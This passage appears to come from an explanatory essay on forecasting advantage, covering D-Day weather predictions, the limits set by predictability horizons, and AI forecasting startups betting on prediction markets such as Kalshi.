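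That foresight came largely from better observations. Most weather reaches Europe from the west, and the Allies controlled the Atlantic, so they had reports from ships and stations that the Germans lacked. The foresight was valuable only because more than 150,000 soldiers were ready to land.

Under the horizon formula, if errors always grow at the same rate, a side whose measurements are ten times as precise can forecast the same number of days further ahead, however much both sides improve. If the horizon has a fixed maximum, as Lorenz argued for the atmosphere, this lead shrinks as both sides approach it. It is unknown which case applies to wars and markets, and the answer would affect how much a superintelligence could gain from foresight against rivals with good AI tools of their own.

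Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, directly reward a small lead in forecasting. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi. Luck probably helped a great deal, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Many more people bet small sums and lost them, but they don't appear in the news. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, started with $100,000 in June and had gained 6% by September.

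The lead may not last, because others can buy similar AI forecasting systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy them, and that one forecasting company, Mantic, has also worked for the British government. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate the betting sites soon, at which point a new AI forecaster would mostly be betting against other AI systems.
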